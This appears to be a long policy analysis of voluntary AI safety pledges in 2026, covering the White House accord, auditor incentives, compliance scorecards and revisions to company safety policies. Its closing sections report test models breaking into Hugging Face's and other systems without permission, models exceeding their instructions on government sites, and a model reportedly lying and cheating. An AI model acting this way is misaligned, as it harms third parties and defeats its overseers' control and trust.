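Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Courts can enforce a constitution, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing the accord. Trump did say that the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against misleading claims.

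So the phrase adds nothing in law, but it may matter in practice, because six prominent people put their own names to specific steps in front of a president who can help or hinder their businesses in many ways. An executive who signed in person can't easily claim later not to have known about the promise.

The steps are also concrete enough for someone to catch a company lying about them. A promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to be false, but a statement that a company has an external auditor can be. If a company falsely told investors that it had one, they might have a claim under securities law. This matters more as AI companies, including Anthropic, prepare to sell shares to the public. But securities law, like the rule against deceptive advertising, does little for people who never relied on the company's statements.

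Opinions of the accord depend partly on what people expect to follow it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start". Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, since the American people suffer the consequences of unsafe decisions. The signatories accepted that in time "it may make sense to codify" the four layers in law. This is weaker than the 2023 wording, which treated regulation as the expected outcome of the companies' commitments. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’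 executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The deadlines set in December

In October 2026 the White House created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates given in a statement the White House posted that evening.

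By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also "aim" for the independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check. In January, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. A government body is now asking the companies about their progress, which the original page did not provide for. If the task force keeps asking and reacts to bad answers, it could become a forum in Bovens's sense.

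Oddly, the timetable has the companies hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan points out, so the board committee could hold its first review without an audit to read. The companies are also free to miss the deadlines. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the Semafor report that broke the story, which calls the accord "nonbinding".

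### Whether the government already approves releases

The day after the meeting, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) suggested in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the government controls developers more tightly than this. They wrote that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, American developers already seek something like a licence, though no statute requires one.

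In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, counts such partnerships and the White House commitments as existing building blocks of a safety system. The agreements let the government test a model but do not require the developer to wait for permission to release it.

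A developer might wait anyway. The federal government is a large customer, it controls exports of advanced chips, and its officials can make trouble for a company in many smaller ways. A company that expects to need their goodwill may treat an objection as a refusal. This would explain how a legally voluntary review can be hard to decline, but Hashim and colleagues make their remark in passing and do not describe how approval works. Trump's comments at the signing suggest that companies have more freedom than this. He told reporters it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, and he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

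Pre-release review still appears to be voluntary in law, though the largest developers may have little real freedom to ignore it. The audits are separate, and no one has suggested that a company must pass one before releasing a model.

Informal approval would also fill the largest gap in the table, because the company could suffer a real consequence, but it would be a strange kind of accountability. A developer that loses an informal argument has no ruling to appeal, and the public cannot find out which models officials questioned or why they dropped their objections. The outcome may depend on how well the company gets on with the administration. Officials may also care about only some of the harm. A task force under the head of the intelligence agencies has good reason to worry about biological weapons and attacks on power grids, but it might well approve a model that is very good at writing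 phishing messages.

### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

The accord relies mainly on an external auditor to answer the charge that companies assess themselves. The auditor can examine test results, security logs and the instructions staff actually follow, which outsiders can't see, without passing them to competitors. It can also find faults that managers would want to fix if they knew about them. The audit creates a record, so directors cannot later say nobody warned them.

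Audits can strengthen a pledge even without fines. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of discovery, only a penalty above $205 million would deter the developer from breaking its promise. If an audit raised the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty of about $26 million would be enough, and losing a few important customers or researchers might well cost the developer that much. But this works only if the customers and researchers learn what the auditor found. Under the accord, the findings go to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to publish them. If the directors keep a bad audit to themselves, the chance that anyone else discovers the breach is still 10%.

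A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that it finds too strict, which gives an auditor that wants to keep the contract a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and three other economists, tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

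For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. The factories also had a stronger motive to want false readings than AI companies have under the accord, because a regulator could punish them for bad ones. On the other hand, smoke is far easier to measure than the safety of a model, and uncertain measurements give an auditor more room to please a client.

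Supporters of AI audits often compare them with financial audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects independent AI auditors to act like accounting firms, checking safety procedures and compliance with the law. Companies choose and pay their accountants, so payment by the client cannot by itself make an audit worthless. But financial audits also have several other safeguards. Accountants judge a company's books by rules the company did not write, listed companies must publish the auditor's opinion, and investors can sue over a false one.

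Even those protections were not enough at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit would have put both fees at risk. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and set up a board that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine them. The AI accord has one feature of this system, a committee of independent directors that receives the auditor's reports. It has no common standard, no published opinion and nobody to inspect the auditors.

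The missing standard may come from the industry. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to work on standards and best practices. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a joint body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That organisation is private and the brokers it oversees fund it, but it can fine them or expel them from the business because American law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises it. An AI body without the same legal support would depend on its members choosing to stay when it ruled against them.

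Legislators have proposed other ways to make checks independent. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, a revised House bill, would have independent verification organisations evaluate models within a system run by a new federal regulator. The SAFE AI Act, another House proposal, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

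## Studies that score companies against their pledges

Outside researchers have tried to find out whether AI companies keep their joint pledges. They turn each pledge into yes-or-no questions, search for public evidence on each question, and average the results.

The most thorough study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scores the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

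### How a promise becomes a score

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. It earned nothing if the documents gave too little detail or the researchers found none. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

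In the seventh commitment, on research into social risks, the companies promised in general terms to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. The researchers scored these as four indicators, worth one point each. The White House never said how much empowerment is enough, so the researchers decided that a company's documents had to identify a trust and safety team and indicate that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met that test. Twelve companies got the point for safety research. Google was the only company to get all four points, and the average score for the commitment was 55%.

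Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child abuse, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse material there. Wang and colleagues knew this, but they credited any constructive step, even by a company that also did the opposite, because they wanted a consistent minimum standard. A company can therefore score well while acting in ways that undermine its promise.

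Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole group then settled the disagreements. The agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because companies earned about half of the available points, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 50% of the time. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

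### What the White House study found

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest with 13%. Every indicator has equal weight in these scores, so the commitment to publish reports, which has seven indicators, counts more than three times as much as the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws, which has two. If each commitment had equal weight, the average would be 49% and Microsoft would rank above Google.

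Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The later group had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so lack of time is a weak explanation for the gap. The date of signing may not matter much, since Inflection signed in July and scored 37%. The other six July signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, and the ten companies outside the forum averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure what these companies would have done anyway.

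The lowest-scoring commitment was the one to guard model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies on zero. That count includes Palantir, but the detailed scores give Palantir full marks, which would mean ten zeros and an average of 23%. Some of the zeros may be harmless. Several of these companies do little model development, so they have few weights to guard, and Meta and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of their main models. A company with good security may also keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this, but each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so some disclosure is possible.

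Companies scored highest, at 92%, on the commitment to mark AI-made sound and images. Those without models that generate sound or images got full marks automatically. The eight with such models averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment.

Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* reached broadly similar conclusions by asking the companies directly. She contacted the seven original signatories a year after they signed, and six replied, according to Wang and colleagues. She found progress on testing and on marking AI content, but less on sharing information and on reports from outsiders.

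Wang and colleagues mainly criticize the White House for creating no mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done. This left companies to assess their own compliance, and they were sometimes generous. Meta counted publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits as sharing information about risks, but the researchers counted it only as public reporting. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders to find bugs without saying that the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the steps it has taken.

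They recommend that governments word commitments precisely and say what evidence would show that a company has met them. Governments should also fit commitments to each company's role, since it makes little sense to ask a company that has no models to protect model weights. Finally, they should have companies publish evidence, for instance in a report six months after signing. The White House took some of this advice in a 2024 set of commitments on AI-generated sexual images, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties suited to their platforms. The September 2026 accord moves back towards the older approach by applying the same controls to Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, as to OpenAI.

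### Whether companies keep the promises that pay

One explanation for such uneven scores is that companies keep promises that also benefit them commercially and neglect those that only cost them money. The economic model of care would predict this. The table sorts the eight commitments by who gains most when a company keeps them, though the sorting is a matter of judgement.

| Commitment | Average score | Who gains most |
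|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 92% | People whom fakes might deceive |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | Customers, from reports on abilities; everyone else, from reports on risks |
| Research social risks | 55% | Users and the public |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Governments, other developers and the public |
| Test for dangerous abilities | 35% | Mostly people outside the company |
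| Help with society's major problems | 35% | The public, and the company if it sells the results |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% | The company, its customers and the public |
| Guard model weights | 23% | The company, and people whom a thief might harm |

The scores for individual commitments don't fit well with the claim that companies keep the commitments that serve their own interests. Securing model weights scored lowest, even though developers have an obvious commercial reason to do it, because a thief could copy for free what they spent heavily to train. Marking AI-generated content scored highest, even though it mainly protects people who never bought the product. The low score for security doesn't refute the claim, however, because companies may be protecting their weights without disclosing it.

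The commitment to publish reports is a fairer test because a company that stays silent has broken it. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which is similar to advertising. Fifteen listed unsuitable uses for their models, which may help a company if a customer misuses one. Consistent with the claim, only seven reported on risks to society, and only five published safety evaluations.

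However, all five companies that published safety evaluations belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has only six members. OpenAI published its evaluations but didn't earn the points for reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses, although customers would find both useful. So the leading developers often published evaluations that were supposed to be unprofitable, while the smaller signatories didn't.

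The cost of keeping a pledge may explain the companies' scores better than profit does. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum on AI safety, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Marking images is also fairly cheap once companies have agreed on a common standard, as many of these had. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their 2024 testing agreements. Eight companies had outsiders test their models, but only two showed that their tests covered every risk named in the commitment. None got the point for helping citizens to understand AI.

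Wang and colleagues did not set out to test this pattern, and patterns are easy to find after seeing the scores. But if companies tend to keep the cheap promises, outsiders have reason to worry about the expensive ones, such as promises to test thoroughly for misuse.

### Tracking the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a safety policy by February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025 the list included ten of the 16 original signatories. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu (a Chinese developer now called Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates were missing.

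The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, used a stricter test and got a worse result. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker checked whether each company had met every part of the promise, and most had not, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta and xAI were among those that failed, though both had published something. Whether most of the 16 companies complied therefore depends on the test. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published policy in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline.

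A published policy may also contain very little. Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 policies in their study against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

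The standards come from industries that have had decades to develop them, which AI companies could reasonably object to, but a company could score 51%, almost three times the median, by combining the best practices already present in other developers' policies. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who decides on safety and who checks the decision, where the combined policy would score 75% against a median of 20%. It would score only 28% for analysing risk, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do this well, but companies don't need more mature science to say who has the final decision.

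### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades developers about twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. The fourth and newest edition came out in July 2026, uses evidence up to 3 June, and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas.

The institute's staff gather evidence from public documents, news reports, tests of the companies' models and a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F in the areas they know best. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the area grades. The "current harms" area includes safety tests, serious incidents and military use, and the "existential safety" area covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

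| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Information sharing | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | C- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | D- | F |
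| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F | F |

Of the eight companies that the experts graded both times, four received lower grades and only Meta received a higher one. Some of the change may come from the method, because the institute added the indicators on incidents and military use for this edition and one new expert joined the panel. But the experts also objected to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakening or dropping their pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

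The index supports the claim about costly promises more than the White House study does. A promise to pause while rivals continue is about as expensive as any a company can make. None of the nine companies had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people to cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. These trials and reviews cost money and mainly protect people outside the company. The very low grades for existential safety are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, however much they spend.

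Some indicators depend on a company's relations with the institute. One records whether the company completed the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed a statement the institute organised in 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. The experts also gave a little credit to companies that had no safety policy but had signed safety pledges, so a company can raise its score with a promise it hasn't kept.

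The companies work under different laws, which makes them harder to compare but also provides some evidence about binding rules. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), found that Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline of accountability on some indicators than Western companies had. But Mistral came last in 2026 although it is based in the EU, which has one of the strictest AI laws. The EU had not yet begun to enforce that law's rules on general-purpose models when the institute gathered its evidence.

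### Disclosure, conduct and the missing comparison

Most of these scores measure what companies publish. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight White House commitments included a promise to tell the public anything, so a company may have kept the other seven without leaving evidence. They still think it fair to count silence against a company that made its promises so publicly. This is a reasonable standard for accountability, since outsiders can't judge conduct they can't see, but it is a poor way to find out how safe a company is.

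In the index, for example, Meta's overall grade is better than those of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, partly because it has published a safety policy and they have not. But both Chinese companies did better than Meta on current harms, where the evidence includes tests of the models and real incidents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer scorecard that directly measures how models behave when they act as autonomous agents. It found large differences between models, with open-weight models doing worst. Trackers like this can reveal an unsafe model even if its developer publishes excellent documents, but they can't show whether the developer kept a promise to guard its weights or to brief the government.

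The Future of Life Institute hopes that its grades will put pressure on companies through their reputations. But the easiest way to improve a score based on documents is to publish better documents. The grades therefore mainly put pressure on companies that disclose little, and put little on a company that writes well about weak safeguards.

These studies cannot show what the companies would have done without a pledge. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed. The index includes two companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Both scored higher than Mistral, which did sign, but three companies are far too few to support a conclusion.

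The best evidence that a pledge had an effect is the timing of the safety policies that companies pledged in Seoul to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before they signed, so the pledge cannot explain those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all released a policy or a draft in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit at which the policies were due. They very probably wrote those documents because of the deadline. Nobody has measured whether the companies then spent more on safety.

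## What companies did when their own safety policies became costly

Writing a safety policy takes a developer little effort, but following it later can delay a product or interrupt the training of a new model. Since 2025 several leading developers have faced such disruptions or seen them coming. Some stopped work for weeks, and others published late or rewrote their commitments.

### How a company safety policy works

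Most company safety policies set a threshold for each dangerous ability they cover, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add certain safeguards before releasing the model, and sometimes before training it further.

Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company used automated tests and experts' assessments to place Astra at this level, the first of its models to be placed there. The company then had to guard against misuse by criminals and harmful actions by the model itself.

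Much of this depends on the company's judgement. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards as a whole were good enough for release. But the framework doesn't set a minimum refusal rate, so an outsider can't tell whether 91.5% is a pass.

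Tests can also be inconclusive. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But Anthropic (2026) admits that passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials would provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results come in.

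The company also controls the text of its policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect part of the board. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. This prevents secret changes, but nobody outside the company has to approve a change that suits it. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 8 July the company had reached *Version 3.4*. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it also means the company may have dropped a promise by the time keeping it would be expensive.

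The best-known cases are a skewed sample. The public usually hears of one because a company announced its own restraint or an outsider complained. When a developer quietly skips a test or drops a dangerous project, it goes unreported. The known cases can therefore show that companies sometimes keep costly promises and sometimes weaken them, but not how often. Nobody can rerun a decision without the pledge, either, so any view of what the pledge changed has to rest on timing and the reasons companies gave.

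### A late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Within a week anyone could use it for free. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on its major new models, and in Seoul it again promised public transparency.

Google said the release was "experimental" and that documentation would follow. It published a six-page summary on 16 April, three weeks after the release, and added some information about outside testing later that month. In June it made the model generally available and published a longer technical report. In an open letter in August, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

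If Google had finished its tests before March, as it implied, the report itself would have been a very small burden. The larger one would have been holding back a leading model for three weeks while someone wrote it. The pledge did not change the release date. It seems to have mainly affected the label, since an "experimental" model arguably fell outside the promise. The pledge may still have made Google publish the report sooner, and it gave the parliamentarians a written promise to hold the company to. Nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone, but for three weeks outsiders had no way to judge a product that was already in use.

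### Exceptions for what rivals do

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception since October 2024.

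A sensible argument for such a clause is that a careful company protects few people by refusing to sell its model if criminals can already get what they want from a careless company's model.

The problem is that each company counts only the harm its own model adds. Suppose that one model without safeguards lets fraudsters steal $100 million a year, and that a second raises the total to only $110 million because most fraudsters need just one. Given the other's model, each developer can correctly conclude that its own adds $10 million. Their estimates add up to $20 million, and neither developer takes responsibility for the other $90 million. Restoring the safeguards on both models would prevent the whole $110 million in losses, but neither company can achieve that alone, which is a good reason for a rule that covers both.

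OpenAI's clause changed the company's safety commitment before the company needed to invoke the clause. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it justified the decision by the strength of its own safeguards, without citing a rival's actions.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set out a system of safety levels that required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its progress outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. The 2024 revision kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a much more conditional commitment.

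| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | When it lacks the safeguards that a model's abilities call for | When its safeguards fall short and either it has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Safeguards for more capable models | A list of controls for each safety level, with the higher levels largely undefined | A strong argument that the developer has contained the risk, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to meet alone |
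| Status of its plans | Requirements for training and releasing models | Public goals that Anthropic can revise and on which it grades itself |

The new duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Version 3.0 also does not commit Anthropic to any delay when it is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak, because it then has no clear lead and not all its rivals are careful. The models of competition predict the most pressure to cut safety in this kind of race.

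Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also said that its tests had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the highest safeguards, it said, might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to guarantee that it would comply, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it attributed the change to "heightened competition" and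 a lack of effective regulation.

These reasons are respectable, and they are close to what critics of self-governance had predicted. A company found that it could not keep a unilateral promise in a competitive market, and said it would be better for third parties to govern every developer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and examines how far Anthropic broke its word. He also presents the defence made by Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake, though he was not at Anthropic when it made those commitments. If Karnofsky is right, openly correcting the mistake is better than pretending to comply, but people who trusted Anthropic because of the 2023 promise had no say in the correction.

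The old policy does seem to have changed Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company switched on its third level of safeguards, which include filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons, although it was not certain that its new model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic credits the policy with making it build better filters, and the timing supports this, though the company says the cost was reasonable. But eight days before releasing the model, it narrowed the policy's security requirement so that it no longer covered some thefts by its own employees.

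The effect of the 2026 revision is harder to determine. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while others went on, had "not yet arisen". The revision therefore reversed no known decision, but it removed a reason to stop later. That August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Only Anthropic now has the evidence to determine whether the old policy would have required a pause.

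Version 3.0 strengthens some duties to explain. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and show the complete version to most staff. If it relies on the argument that its rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the report, which must state how high the overall risk is. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms. But their review is compulsory only for highly capable models, and only when Anthropic's leaders decide that the published report leaves out something important. In Bovens's terms, the company now promises more information and debate, but it still decides the consequences.

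### The breaches of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The 2023 White House pledge did not cover this kind of harm.

The most serious case hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI, whose models were behind the breach, noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to OpenAI's technical report. It told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after that.

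The breach reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and outsiders copied four private code repositories and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Modal Labs, another technology company, also reported unauthorised access (Fortune, 2026). The same models got into OpenAI's own internal systems, so OpenAI bore some of the harm and had a selfish reason to fix the problem.

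OpenAI ran the main investigation, and its own Safety and Security Committee oversaw it. The company also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI (2026) said that the two research organisations would publish the terms of their work along with their findings. Hugging Face, an unusually well-equipped victim, produced its own account. Unlike the pensioner in the phishing example, it had security staff who could reconstruct the attack and a chief executive whom journalists wanted to quote.

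Anthropic looked for similar problems only after it heard about OpenAI's. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic wrote that neither it nor its testing partner had known of any problem before that search. In August, while collecting records to give to METR, it discovered a fourth incident, from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and notified everyone affected. The January breach came to light about seven months late, and only because Anthropic was preparing for an outside review, which is a point in favour of external evaluators even when they cannot punish anyone.

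In September OpenAI disclosed more cases from the summer in which its models had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal government websites, including those of the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The models obtained only public information, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI warned the agencies itself.

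In its July announcement, OpenAI offered Hugging Face help with the investigation and access to models for cyber defence. The announcement did not mention compensation, though the two companies might have settled privately. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation and said he saw no malicious intent. Courts may yet have to decide who is liable for breaches like this. OpenAI spent heavily on preventing another breach, which is desirable under the economic model, but that spending does not compensate anyone harmed by the first one.

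The safety policies did little to prevent any of this. OpenAI had closely monitored the work it considered riskiest, but it admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools. No pledge gave the victims a right to be told, to question the company or to claim their costs. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to Gao's report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). In Washington, Representative Ted Lieu pressed for a bill that would make developers keep the ability to shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu).

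### Pauses and a shelved model

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. Anthropic paused some tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training on unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

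These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always override safety. OpenAI held back its largest training run while rivals were free to continue, the opposite of what the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But its published framework was probably not the main reason. OpenAI described the new measures as going beyond the framework, and it had just lost control of models inside its own network, a problem almost any company would stop to fix.

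Astra, which had no part in the breach, offers better evidence that a written promise changed a decision. On 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level, which triggered the strictest security and additional monitoring. Much of the work on the model stayed on hold until OpenAI could move it to safer systems. The company then limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and released the model on 3 September. The response and its timing fit the threshold, so the framework very likely caused a delay of some weeks.

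Other factors besides the framework also influenced the delay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that some of it came from the general pause after the breach. TechSpot raised the possibility that a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had played a part. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and another breach would have badly hurt its share price. The threat of a federal law was probably weak, since President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

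OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after it disclosed the incidents on government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Three days later it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls the decision a delay, while Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cancelled the launch.

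OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a finished model, but a smaller one than it might seem, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month and customers still had something new to buy. It also announced this the day before its president joined Trump to sign the White House accord, when a show of restraint benefited the company more than usual.

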